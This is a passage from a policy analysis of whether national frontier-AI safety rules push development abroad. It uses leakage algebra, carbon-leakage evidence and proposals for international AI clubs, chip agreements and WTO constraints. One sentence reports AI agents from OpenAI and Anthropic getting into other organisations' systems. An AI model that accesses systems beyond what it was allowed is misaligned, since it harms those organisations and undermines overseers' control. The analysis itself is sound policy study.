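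A national requirement solves part of this problem because it binds every lab in the country at once, but it leaves foreign competitors free to continue. In July 2026, more than 1,200 lab employees asked the US government to back an international framework and to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary, according to Fortune (2026).

### A test for leakage

Some simple algebra shows how much displacement a rule can tolerate. Suppose that each unit of development at home carries a risk of r0 without the rule and r1 with it, and that each unit abroad carries a risk of rf. The rule pushes a share L of home development abroad, and the total amount of development stays the same. Total risk per unit was r0, and it becomes:

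(1 − L) × r1 + L × rf

If foreign development is riskier than home development was before the rule, total risk falls as long as:

L < (r0 − r1) / (rf − r1)

If each unit of development carries a risk of 1 at home without the rule (r0), 0.6 at home under the rule (r1), and 1.5 abroad (rf), the rule lowers total risk as long as less than 0.4 / 0.9, or about 44%, of the work moves abroad. Total risk cannot rise above its earlier level, however much work moves, if foreign developers are no riskier than domestic ones were without the rule.

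The limit changes a lot with the inputs, as the table shows for r0 = 1.

| Risk at home with the rule | Limit if foreign risk is 1.5 | Limit if foreign risk is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 17% | 5% |
| 0.6 | 44% | 17% |
| 0.2 | 62% | 29% |

If a rule barely improves safety, moving even a little development abroad can cancel the gain. These numbers are only illustrations, because nobody has measured any of the three risks for AI.

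#### Development that disappears

Some of the work a rule stops at home will never be done elsewhere. Economists who study climate policy measure this with the leakage rate, the share of the suppressed activity that reappears in places without the rule. The simple test sets this rate at 100%. With the same three risks, a rule that stopped 60% of home development would still lower total risk at any leakage rate below 84%. Even a rule that stopped all home development would lower total risk at a rate below 67%. The world would also lose any benefits of the models that were never built, including any help they would have given in defending against other models.

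#### A rival that speeds up

Foreign developers might also expand because a competitor has slowed down. Suppose they already do half as much work as home developers, at a risk of 1.5 per unit, and nobody relocates. The rule lowers risk at home by 0.4, so foreign developers would have to expand by 53% to cancel that reduction.

Strict rules at home could instead slow development abroad. *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* (2026) reports an argument that China's progress depends closely on the pace of American progress, so American regulation would slow both. This is plausible to the extent that Chinese labs learn by copying American models, a question on which the House committees and OpenAI's Dean Ball disagree.

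#### Risk that depends on who is first

Some dangers depend mostly on who reaches a capability first. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) models such a race. At every step, each team either takes safety precautions or skips them, and the chance of a disaster grows with the number of times the winner skipped them. Under some conditions, everyone would be better off if all the teams took precautions, but each team does better by skipping them. A rule solves this problem if it binds every team, but if some teams are exempt, they may win the race as a result.

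The leakage test still works in this case if L is the fraction by which the rule reduces home developers' chance of winning. Suppose they have a 90% chance of winning without the rule. The probability of disaster is 10% if they win without the rule, 6% if they win with it, and 15% if a foreign developer wins. The overall risk without the rule is 10.5%. With the rule, it reaches 10.5% only if home developers' chance of winning falls to 50%, which makes L 44%.

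In practice that chance would fall most sharply once the delay caused by a rule exceeded the developer's lead. A developer with a six-month lead can spend three months on a safety case and probably still finish first. If the regulator takes nine months, the developer probably loses.

### What compliance costs

The disclosure laws now in force cost very little to obey. In 2025 Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, asked several AI models to estimate how much work New York's RAISE Act, then a bill, would require. Their estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year. At $200 an hour, the highest estimate comes to $562,000, less than 0.01% of annual profit for a hypothetical developer with $20 billion in revenue. Language models are an odd source for such estimates, but even a cost a hundred times higher would not drive developers abroad.

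A 2021 study for the European Commission estimated that a company selling a high-risk AI system would pay between €193,000 and €330,000 to set up a quality-management system, and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. Such costs can hurt a small company, but the estimates are for products such as recruitment software and are of little use for judging the costs for frontier models.

Developers' behaviour also suggests that the duties are light. Five months after Lehane complained of burdensome state laws in his submission, OpenAI (2025) told California's governor that it would sign the EU's code of practice. It said the code contained requirements similar to many that California was considering.

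Nobody has published a good estimate of what it would cost developers to meet an affirmative safety requirement for frontier models. Nuclear power gives some idea of how expensive it can be to prove that a technology is safe. The American company NuScale spent more than $500 million preparing its application for approval of a small reactor design, and regulators then took more than three years to complete their technical review. For a frontier lab, the delay would be a much bigger problem than the expense of applying. A three-month worldwide delay could cost the hypothetical developer more than 2,500 times the highest cost estimate for the RAISE Act.

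### Evidence from environmental rules

Environmental economists have studied displacement for decades, since factories can also move to escape strict rules. Most early work on carbon leakage, the rise in emissions abroad that offsets cuts at home, relied on simulations of world trade. *The Role of Border Carbon Adjustment in Unilateral Climate Policy* (Böhringer, Balistreri and Rutherford, 2012) compared twelve such models. In each, most industrialised countries cut their emissions by 20% and the rest of the world took no action. Leakage offset between 5% and 19% of the cuts, with an average of 12%.

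*Climate Change Policy, Market Structure, and Carbon Leakage* (Babiker, 2005) reports a far worse result from a simulation in which a few large producers dominate energy-intensive industries and their costs fall as they grow. Leakage reached 130% in one case, so the policy increased world emissions. Frontier AI also has a few large producers and strong economies of scale, which makes this the most worrying simulation for anyone applying the climate evidence to AI.

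#### Measured effects

The EU emissions trading system makes power stations and factories hold a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. In *Searching for Carbon Leaks in Multinational Companies*, Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues (2022) studied its effect on companies that already operated in several regions and could therefore shift production easily. They compared the regional emissions of 1,122 companies from 2007 to 2014, including 261 that the system covered, and found no evidence that it had moved emissions out of Europe.

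*Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change?* (Colmer, Martin and colleagues, 2024) compared French manufacturers inside the EU Emissions Trading System with similar ones outside it. The regulated companies cut their emissions by 14% to 16% without shrinking detectably, and they did not appear to be outsourcing their most polluting work.

However, *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage* (Aichele and Felbermayr, 2015) estimated that committing to an emissions target under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, increased the carbon embodied in a country's imports from countries without targets by about 8%.

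The European results are good evidence about rules that cost companies little, because permits were cheap for much of the period and governments gave many of them away to the industries most likely to leave. The results therefore provide some evidence about disclosure duties, which are also cheap, but little about a rule that could keep a company's main product off the market for months.

#### Pollution havens

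Stricter rules have moved some industries. In *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Industrial Activity*, Greenstone (2002) compared American counties that faced tougher limits under the Clean Air Act with counties that did not. Over 15 years, the stricter counties lost about 590,000 jobs relative to the others. The national loss was smaller, because a job that moved from a strict county to a lax one counts twice in that comparison. Companies could move between counties without leaving the country, so the study is more relevant to state AI laws than to federal ones.

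*US Environmental Regulation and FDI* (Hanna, 2010) found that the Clean Air Act led regulated American multinationals to increase their foreign assets by 5.3% and their foreign output by 9%. These companies did not favour developing countries, which suggests that companies leaving a strict jurisdiction do not necessarily look for the laxest one.

Battery recycling is the closest match to the full displacement argument. In 2009 the United States cut its limit for lead in the air by 90%. Tanaka, Teshima and Verhoogen (2022) found in *North-South Displacement Effects of Environmental Regulation* that lead levels near American plants dropped sharply, while exports of used batteries to Mexico rose markedly. Mexican recycling plants expanded, and babies born within two miles of them had worse health at birth than babies born slightly further away. All the steps of the argument up to the fourth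 happened, and harm shifted from the United States to Mexico. Whether total harm rose depends on how many people live near the plants in each country.

#### How far the evidence carries over

*Footloose and Pollution-Free* (Ederington, Levinson and Minier, 2005) found that regulation affects trade most in industries that can move easily, and that the dirtiest industries are often the hardest to move. Used batteries can cross the border in a truck, and a trained AI model is even easier to move. But frontier labs depend on chips, investors and a government that would probably stop them from leaving.

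Carbon dioxide also does the same damage wherever it comes from, so climate studies measure only how much activity moves. For AI, the fourth step matters just as much, and these studies provide no evidence on it. They also don't cover a race in which the first producer might gain a decisive advantage, so environmental evidence has almost no bearing on the strongest version of the displacement argument.

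### *Mutually Assured Deregulation*

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, gives the fullest reply to the idea that countries must give up safety rules to win an AI race. Abiri calls this idea the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it depends on three assumptions: that a faster country gains a lasting lead, that regulation seriously delays development, and that being first adds more security than hasty development takes away.

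Abiri points out that national leads in AI disappear quickly. In Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. The gap narrowed even though the United States had more computing power and investment. Published research, leaked models and researchers who change employers spread knowledge between countries.

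This is a good argument against promises of permanent dominance, but it does less to address the fear of losing a race. A short lead is easier to lose, and if AI systems speed up the development of their successors, a few months could matter enormously. Votes on chatbot answers are also weak evidence about unreleased models.

Abiri relies mainly on evidence from other industries to show that regulation need not cause delay. Britain's financial regulator set up a "sandbox" where firms could test new products under supervision, and participants got authorisation 40% faster than through the normal procedure. At the US Food and Drug Administration, median review times for new drugs fell from 26.6 months before a 1992 reform to about 9.9 months since 2012, even as approvals increased. Abiri concludes that fixed deadlines and clear standards make strict review faster.

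Even 9.9 months is longer than Sacks's estimate of the American lead. A drug regulator can also take its time without worrying that a foreign company's untested drug will make its own patients ill. The sandbox evidence has a different weakness, since the regulator chose which firms could take part. Abiri also cites a survey of investors as early evidence on AI regulation, but the survey was about digital assets.

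Abiri concedes that bad rules can be very expensive, citing the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law passed after the 2008 financial crisis, which added more than $50 billion a year to banks' costs. He concludes that how a country regulates matters more than whether it does. This undermines the claim that any safety rule means losing to China, though it doesn't rule out the narrower claim that a slow approval process could lead to losing the race.

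Abiri argues that racing harms security because it gives more people access to cyberweapons and help with biological weapons, and makes it more likely that somebody deploys a system nobody can control. Supporters of racing could accept this and reply that the same dangers will arrive anyway, from a country with worse intentions. The disagreement is then about whether a rule at home makes foreign developers more reckless, less reckless or neither.

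### Chinese and American caution

China also regulates AI, and in some respects started earlier than the United States. Baidu's chatbot ERNIE Bot waited about six months for its security assessment under China's 2023 measures on generative AI, according to research that Abiri cites. Once the paperwork became standard, most of the leading models cleared the process within weeks, and regulators had registered 346 services by March 2025.

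The six-month wait matters because few American models have faced a comparable one. It shows that Beijing will delay a national champion's flagship product despite competitive pressure when it cares enough about the risk.

However, China was mostly concerned with political risk. The measures require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and a model can meet that requirement while explaining how to break into a power grid. Regulators also dropped a plan for general licensing from the draft, which Abiri cites as an example of the Regulation Sacrifice in Beijing. His article thus treats China both as a strict regulator and as a country that relaxes its rules to win. Both descriptions are partly true, because China has kept its content controls but loosened procedures that would slow developers.

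Chinese developers have an uneven record on severe risks. Seventeen companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024, but Z.ai has published powerful models with weak safeguards. American developers have had safety failures too, with agents from OpenAI and Anthropic getting into other organisations' systems. In the leakage test, rf is probably above r0 for models that help attackers, because Chinese companies publish the weights of their best models. For loss of control, rf could be higher or lower than r0.

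Governments' attitudes have also shifted. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts President Trump's wish to leave AI alone with the position of China's leader, Xi Jinping. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI say they want to slow down, and that leading figures at Google support a coordinated slowdown. TechRadar's *US and AI bosses ask G20 not to regulate AI* reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, pressed the G20 countries for lighter regulation. An official who opposes domestic rules because foreign ones are weak, and who also asks foreign governments to weaken theirs, is helping to create the weak foreign rules he gives as his reason.

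Foreign governments can also respond to strict rules elsewhere by tightening their own. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) cites research finding that competition between regulators sometimes raises standards. If the Chinese government no longer feared falling behind, it might become stricter, or it might use the opening to catch up. Public evidence does not show which is more likely.

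### Why the kind of duty matters

A disclosure duty will cause very little leakage, because it costs little to comply with and blocks no release. It also reduces risk only modestly, so r1 stays close to r0 and little displacement is tolerable. The duty still passes the test if no developer moves because of it.

An affirmative safety requirement can reduce risk much further, which raises the limit. It also gives some developers a far stronger reason to leave or give up. A developer with good evidence pays for the safety case, waits for an answer and carries on, so the developers that most want to leave are those that expect their models to fail.

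In a hypothetical set of ten models, nine carry a risk of 0.5 each and the tenth carries 5.5, for a total of 10. A regulator approves the nine and blocks the tenth. If the developer releases the blocked model from a country where its risk is 50% higher, the total becomes 4.5 + 8.25, or 12.75. Total risk rises by more than a quarter even though only a tenth of the models moved, far below the 44% limit. If the developer shelves the model instead, total risk falls by more than half, to 4.5.

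The outcome therefore depends less on how much development moves abroad on average than on what happens to the few models that fail. A large American lab would find it hard to take a blocked model abroad, so requiring proof from those labs would bring large benefits, and relocation would undo few of them. The danger is that foreign competitors will build something similar while the American model is held up.

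*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a regulator, the creator of a general-purpose AI model and the specialists who adapt it. It finds that a weak safety standard applied only to the specialists can backfire, while a suitable standard for both the creator and the specialists can improve safety and performance and leave both better off than without regulation. The result is purely theoretical, but it could matter when a foreign developer publishes its model's weights, because the local companies that adapt the model may be the only ones a regulator can reach.

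## Agreements and border measures that close the gap

A strict safety rule gives foreign developers no advantage if their own governments enforce the same rule. Governments could therefore remove the gain from regulatory arbitrage by agreeing on a common standard. But each government would do better still if all the others adopted the standard and it did not. Climate negotiators have struggled with the same problem since the 1990s, and economists have studied two remedies, a club and a border charge.

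### The climate club

*Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) explains why voluntary climate agreements lose members. A country that cuts its emissions pays the whole cost, but most of the benefit goes to other countries. If ten equal countries each considered only their own interest, each would set its carbon price at a tenth of the level best for all ten. Two countries can do better by taking each other's losses into account. But as more join, the best price for the group moves further from the price each member would choose alone, so leaving becomes more tempting. In the simplest version of the model, only groups of two or three countries are stable.

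Nordhaus also simulated the Kyoto Protocol, which had no penalty for staying out, and its membership collapsed in every simulation. In *How to Fix Failing Global Climate Accords* (Foreign Affairs, 2020), he criticized the 2015 Paris accord for the same flaw.

His remedy is a club, a group of states that share a standard and give each other benefits they deny to outsiders. Members would agree on a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff of a few percent on everything they import from non-members. The table shows his estimate of the yearly effect on the United States if the other high-income countries had joined a club with a carbon price of $25 per tonne.

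| Tariff on outsiders | US joins | US stays out | Gain from joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −$1.2 billion | $7.0 billion | −$8.2 billion |
| 4% | $35.5 billion | −$8.6 billion | $44.1 billion |

The United States would lose $15.6 billion in trade if it stayed out, and would gain $36.7 billion by joining and charging tariffs on the remaining outsiders. Members therefore profit from punishing outsiders, which makes the threat of tariffs believable.

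Nordhaus tested 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff in a model world of 15 regions. No region joined the club without a tariff. At carbon prices of $12.50 and $25, a tariff of 2% or 3% brought in nearly every region. At $50, the club needed a tariff of about 5% to achieve more than 90% of the possible gain. At $100, even a 10% tariff left some regions outside, because the cost of cutting emissions had risen much more steeply than the penalty. South Africa, whose economy depends heavily on carbon, joined in 45% of the cases with a tariff, compared with 83% for the EU. These results assume that outsiders do not retaliate.

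### The EU's carbon border adjustment

The EU has chosen a narrower measure, the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM). European producers of goods such as steel and cement pay for their emissions, and the CBAM charges importers a matching price so that production does not move abroad. According to the European Commission's *Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)*, the full system began on 1 January 2026 after a transitional phase that started in 2023.

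Importers must buy a certificate for each tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in making their goods. CMS's *EU CBAM* gives the first quarterly price as €75.36. Certificate sales begin on 1 February 2027 and will cover goods imported in 2026, according to Silva's *European Commission outlines CBAM certificate purchase and surrender timetable* (2026).

At that price, a shipment of steel whose production emitted 200 tonnes would cost the importer €15,072. If the steelmaker had already paid €20 a tonne in its own country, the bill would fall by €4,000. Actual bills will be much lower at first, because the EU still gives its own producers many free permits and reduces the charge on imports to match.

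The deduction for carbon prices paid abroad is the part of CBAM most relevant to AI, because it lets one jurisdiction give credit for another's rules. *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM* (Haas, 2026) lists China, India, South Korea, the United Kingdom and Turkey among the countries whose schemes the EU recognises. An importer can deduct only what the producer paid after rebates and free permits. If the importer relies on the producer's own figures, an independent certifier must check them.

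On 1 December 2026, EU negotiators provisionally agreed to extend CBAM to 417 more products from 2028, mostly industrial goods made largely of steel and aluminium. Without the extension, a company could avoid the charge by importing a finished part instead of the metal. According to EUbusiness' *EU strikes deal to revise EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026), a product qualifies if carbon makes up at least 5% of its cost, imports supply at least 10% of the EU market, and its production emits at least 150,000 tonnes. The extension would raise the value of covered imports from €111 billion to €265 billion a year.

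Nordhaus doubts that charges like this lead countries to adopt a carbon price, because they affect only exported goods. The United States exports less than 1% of its electricity, so a carbon charge at foreign borders would hardly affect its coal-fired power stations. Similarly, a border measure aimed at unsafe products would not cover a frontier model that a company uses only internally. A penalty on the whole country would give its government a reason to regulate that model.

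### What a border measure for AI would act on

At least four things cross borders in the AI industry, and members of a club could set a condition on each.

| What crosses the border | Possible condition | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a hosted model | The model has an accepted safety case, or comes from a certified country | Models used only inside the company |
| Model weights | Platforms and cloud companies refuse unapproved models | Private downloads and copies |
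| Chips | The buyer's country enforces the club's standard | Chips already delivered, and Chinese chips |
| Products built on a model | Importers declare which models they used | Suppliers that don't know or won't say |

The last condition would be the hardest to apply, because customs officers can detect the steel in an imported part but cannot tell from a finished car which AI model helped to design it.

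A fee suits carbon because officials can estimate the tonnes emitted, each tonne does the same damage wherever it comes from, and a few extra tonnes do little harm. A fee for missing safety evidence would have to match the expected damage. Suppose a model had a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The fee would be $100 million, and the hypothetical developer with $900 million in yearly profit in the regulated market would pay it and release the model. If the true chance was 1 in 1,000, the fee should have been $10 billion, more than the developer earns worldwide. Without safety evidence, the regulator cannot tell which probability is right.

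If a foreign developer saved $50 million by skipping tests, a $50 million fee would make competition fair, but customers would still be using an untested model. For an affirmative safety requirement, it is better to keep the developer out of the market until it produces the required evidence. For a disclosure duty, a fee or a fine may be enough.

Unlike Nordhaus's tariff, shutting out a cheap Chinese model would earn members nothing, and their businesses would have to pay more for another one. Domestic developers would gain from the reduced competition, but the businesses that lost the cheaper model would press their governments for exceptions.

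### When a country would join

A country has a reason to join if access to the club is worth more than the cost of compliance plus the gain from staying lax:

B > C + G

B is the value of selling to members and buying their chips and models. C is the cost of complying, minus any safety benefit the country gets only by joining. G is the extra business that a lax country attracts from strict ones. B excludes the general benefit of a safer world, because outsiders enjoy it too.

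Both B and G grow with the club. A larger club is a more valuable market, but it also contains more developers that might want to leave. Suppose a country would gain $10 billion a year from access to a club covering the whole world, and $4 billion from being the only lax place left. Compliance costs $3 billion. If the club covers a share s of the world market, the country joins when:

10s > 3 + 4s

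A country like this joins only if the share is above 50%. Below that, the club may never grow, so the founders need to include some of the largest markets.

Members can lower the threshold by refusing models from lax countries, because a haven attracts fewer developers if they cannot sell to members from there. If G falls from $4 billion to $1 billion, a club covering a third of the market is enough. The haven would still attract developers that want to build models for internal use or give their weights away.

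A stricter standard raises the share of the market a club must cover before a country is better off joining. If an affirmative safety requirement doubled the cost of compliance to $6 billion, the country with the original $4 billion gain would not be better off joining even if every other country had. With the reduced gain, it would join only if the club covered more than two-thirds of the market. These figures are invented, but Nordhaus found the same pattern when he raised the carbon price to $100. A club that required disclosure would therefore be far easier to start than one that required proof of safety.

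### Certifying whole countries

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies or models. It would work as follows:

1. The organisation and national regulators agree on minimum standards.
2. Each country puts them into law, and its own regulator licenses AI developers, large training projects and data centres.
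3. The organisation checks both the law and the regulator's ability to enforce it, then certifies the country.
4. Certified countries refuse imports whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified ones, and can refuse to send them chips.

The licences would cover training as well as deployment, so a country could use them to impose an affirmative safety requirement. A country could lose its certificate because of one badly supervised laboratory, which would hurt all its other AI exporters. Its government therefore has a reason to supervise even a laboratory that sells nothing abroad.

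The organisation could also refuse to certify any country that did not impose the trade restrictions. International punishments often fail because each government hopes that another will bear the burden. This condition would make punishment automatic unless members agreed to stop it. Trager and colleagues concede that this stronger version would be harder to launch and could collapse if a few key markets left.

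Civil aviation already works somewhat like this. A United Nations agency audits how well countries supervise air safety, and the US Federal Aviation Administration separately assesses other countries' regulators. An AI club could likewise combine a common certificate with members' own checks. The club's technical rules would need frequent revision, though. The proposal's illustrative licensing threshold of 10^24 FLOP is a hundredth of the threshold California later adopted.

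### Listing lax countries

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries set up in 1989 to fight money laundering, pressures lax countries without relying on a treaty. Teams of experts evaluate each country's laws against 40 recommendations and judge 11 practical outcomes, such as whether the authorities investigate and prosecute offenders. Countries with serious weaknesses go on a "grey" list and the worst go on a "black" list. Banks elsewhere then treat business with listed countries as risky.

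A 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. The United Arab Emirates, now a major host for AI data centres, was on the grey list from March 2022 until February 2024 and strengthened its enforcement to get off it.

Trager and colleagues report that the share of countries complying with the recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. They add that it is inherently hard to tell how much money laundering the system prevents. A country can pass the right laws and train its officials without catching many criminals.

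The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) lists countries with weak controls on money laundering, and banks scrutinize business with those countries more closely. A similar AI list could name countries whose regulators approved models without examining them. Cloud companies, chip makers and insurers would have to act on it as banks do on the FATF's lists. A list allows more gradual pressure than an import ban, and *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) mentions the FATF as a model for cases where states have reasons to undercut each other's rules. But a bank that ignores the FATF's lists risks losing access to dollars, and AI companies would need an equally strong reason to respect an AI list.

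### Chips for members

Access to advanced chips could give countries a reason to regulate frontier AI. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts exports of nuclear material to countries that do not accept international safeguards. Under the proposed agreement, a country could import large quantities of the best AI chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. National rules would first require developers to give notice of large training runs, and could later require them to argue that a run was acceptably safe before starting it.

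The agreement would need only a few founding members, since the essential chip suppliers are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Countries also cannot rely on stockpiled chips for long, because new generations quickly make old ones uncompetitive. Belfield expects supplier countries to have little tolerance for a "compute haven", the AI equivalent of a tax haven, that used their chips to undercut their rules.

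Adding a safety condition to existing export controls would stop American developers from escaping a purely domestic training rule by moving a training run to Malaysia. The condition would not affect models that already exist, and it would be less effective if developers found ways to build dangerous models with far fewer chips, which Belfield acknowledges is possible.

### Accepting each other's assessments

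Under mutual recognition, countries accept each other's safety assessments, so a developer prepares its evidence only once. This makes it easier to join a club. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) includes mutual recognition among its measures of national AI governance, and records whether a country's accreditation body has joined one of the two main international arrangements. Those arrangements help establish that foreign certifiers are competent, but they do not set how safe a model has to be.

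American and European drug regulators rely on each other's factory inspections, but each decides for itself whether to approve a medicine. AI regulators could similarly share test results and inspections of training records while setting their own limits on risk. If they also had to accept each other's final decisions, developers would apply to the most lenient regulator, a danger the EU has already faced with crypto licences from Malta.

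National laws differ in ways that make even the compromise difficult. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that some countries ban certain uses of AI that others allow under conditions. Laws also differ on who must evaluate a model and whether a bad result has any consequence. A British regulator could hardly rely on a foreign evaluation if the developer was free to ignore the result.

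### Checking that members comply

Certification relies on trusting governments instead of companies. Under the plan from Trager and colleagues, national regulators would inspect their own developers, partly because international inspectors might learn valuable trade secrets. A government that wanted its leading laboratory to win could inspect it leniently and send the organisation a reassuring report. The plan also excludes AI that governments build for military or intelligence purposes, so a government could relabel a project to avoid inspection.

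Chips allow some independent checks. Belfield suggests a registry of advanced chips, random audits and cryptographic messages that would reveal whether a chip was being used in an undeclared training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that a treaty inspectorate would need very different things from such hardware than a domestic regulator does. A domestic regulator can search a data centre if the readings look wrong, but an international inspector needs the host's permission.

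These methods can show that a large run took place, and perhaps roughly how much computation it used, but not that a safety case is sound. Experts would still have to examine the model and the developer's evidence. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) want governments to be able to halt frontier development worldwide, and they count how to monitor known computing power among many unanswered research questions.

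Agreement on inspections could also take years. The International Atomic Energy Agency began work in 1957, but its members did not agree on a model for comprehensive inspections until the early 1970s. In the 1990s, American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention for fear of losing trade secrets, and AI developers might do the same.

### Limits in trade law

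World Trade Organization (WTO) rules normally forbid members from discriminating between trading partners. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) covers goods such as chips and cars, while an agreement on services probably covers access to a hosted model. Both agreements allow restrictions necessary to protect life or health, unless a country uses them for arbitrary discrimination or disguised protectionism. Both also have an exception for essential security interests.

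Trager and colleagues think a well-designed AI club would probably satisfy these rules. Judges would consider how important the aim was, how much the restriction contributed to that aim, how severely it limited trade, and whether a milder alternative was reasonably available. The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, which covers technical requirements for goods, also favours rules based on international standards. A standard from a body open to all countries would therefore be easier to defend than one written by the United States or the European Union.

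An older trade dispute shows where a club could fail. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against an American ban on shrimp from countries not certified as protecting sea turtles. It accepted the ban's aim but objected that the United States had demanded essentially the same programme everywhere and had negotiated seriously with only some countries. In 2001 it upheld a revised version that accepted different programmes of comparable effectiveness. An AI club would similarly have to accept a foreign safety system that worked as well as its own.

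The second case concerned American restrictions on foreign online gambling, which the Appellate Body faulted in 2005 because American law appeared to let domestic companies take remote bets on horse races. A country that demanded proof of safety from foreign developers but only disclosure from its own would have the same problem. Since most frontier AI laws require only disclosure, members would have to require proof of safety at home before they could defend requiring it at the border.

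A ban on products built with uncertified AI would be harder to justify than a ban on the models, because a chair is no more dangerous if an uncertified model was used to design it. Nordhaus's uniform tariff goes further, since it penalises goods unrelated to the problem. He concedes that it conflicts with current trade law and proposes amending the law to allow it.

CBAM will provide a newer test. In September 2026 the WTO agreed to Russia's request for a panel to examine it, after the EU blocked a first request in July. The EU says it is confident the measure is lawful, according to dpa-AFX's *WTO prüft Russlands Vorwürfe gegen EU-Handelsregeln* (2026). Even a clear ruling might not settle the matter, because the WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear new appeals since December 2019, so the losing side can stall the case by appealing.

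### Poorer countries

A country without a frontier developer has little to regulate, but it might still need a certificate to buy chips or sell software. Setting up a competent AI regulator would take a far larger share of a small state's income than of the United States'. Trager and colleagues suggest that the international organisation could monitor companies for states that asked for help, while the states themselves would impose any penalties. Nordhaus would exempt the poorest countries from his club until they reached middle-income status.

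With AI, a blanket exemption would be dangerous because a developer could build a data centre in an exempt country. The club could instead exempt countries only while they had no data centre above a certain size. It would also have to give poorer members a real say in the standards. Belfield expects critics to compare his chip agreement to the nuclear treaty, which lets some countries have a dangerous technology but not others.

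### A club without China

China is the hardest country to fit into any of these designs. It has its own frontier developers, and the United States already denies it the best chips, so threatening to withhold them would add little pressure. Belfield expects an initial club of American allies, with China outside. He argues that, unlike the current controls, his agreement would at least offer China a way to regain access. That offer would matter only if the United States were willing to sell China the chips once it was certified, which would require putting safety ahead of staying in the lead.

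China could also form its own club, though for now it has far fewer chips to offer than the United States. Chinese developers already release model weights that outsiders could use without joining any club, which lowers the value of membership in an American-led one. China can also retaliate, as it showed in 2025 by restricting rare earth exports during its trade dispute with the United States.

A partial club would still stop developers from playing its members off against each other, and it would keep the best American chips out of lax countries. But it would not remove the incentive to race against China. That would require at least a narrow agreement between the American and Chinese governments, perhaps on the largest training runs, with some way for each to check the other.

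### Steps in 2025 and 2026

Governments have built some of the parts separately:

- In February 2025 the United States and Britain declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, which dozens of other countries, including China, had endorsed.
- In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its possible headquarters.
- In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a regular Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Neither can bind a country or a developer.
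- Government AI safety institutes from several countries tested AI agents together in 2025. This is the kind of shared method that mutual recognition would need.
- In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, a declaration on secure supply chains for AI and chips, with partners including Japan and South Korea. The United Arab Emirates joined in January 2026.

Pax Silica comes closest to Belfield's founding group, because it brings together several of the countries that make advanced chips and at least one that wants to host large data centres. It aims to secure supplies and reduce dependence on rivals, and it does not ask members to regulate frontier AI. Adding a safety condition would need the support of an American administration that has been urging other governments to regulate less.
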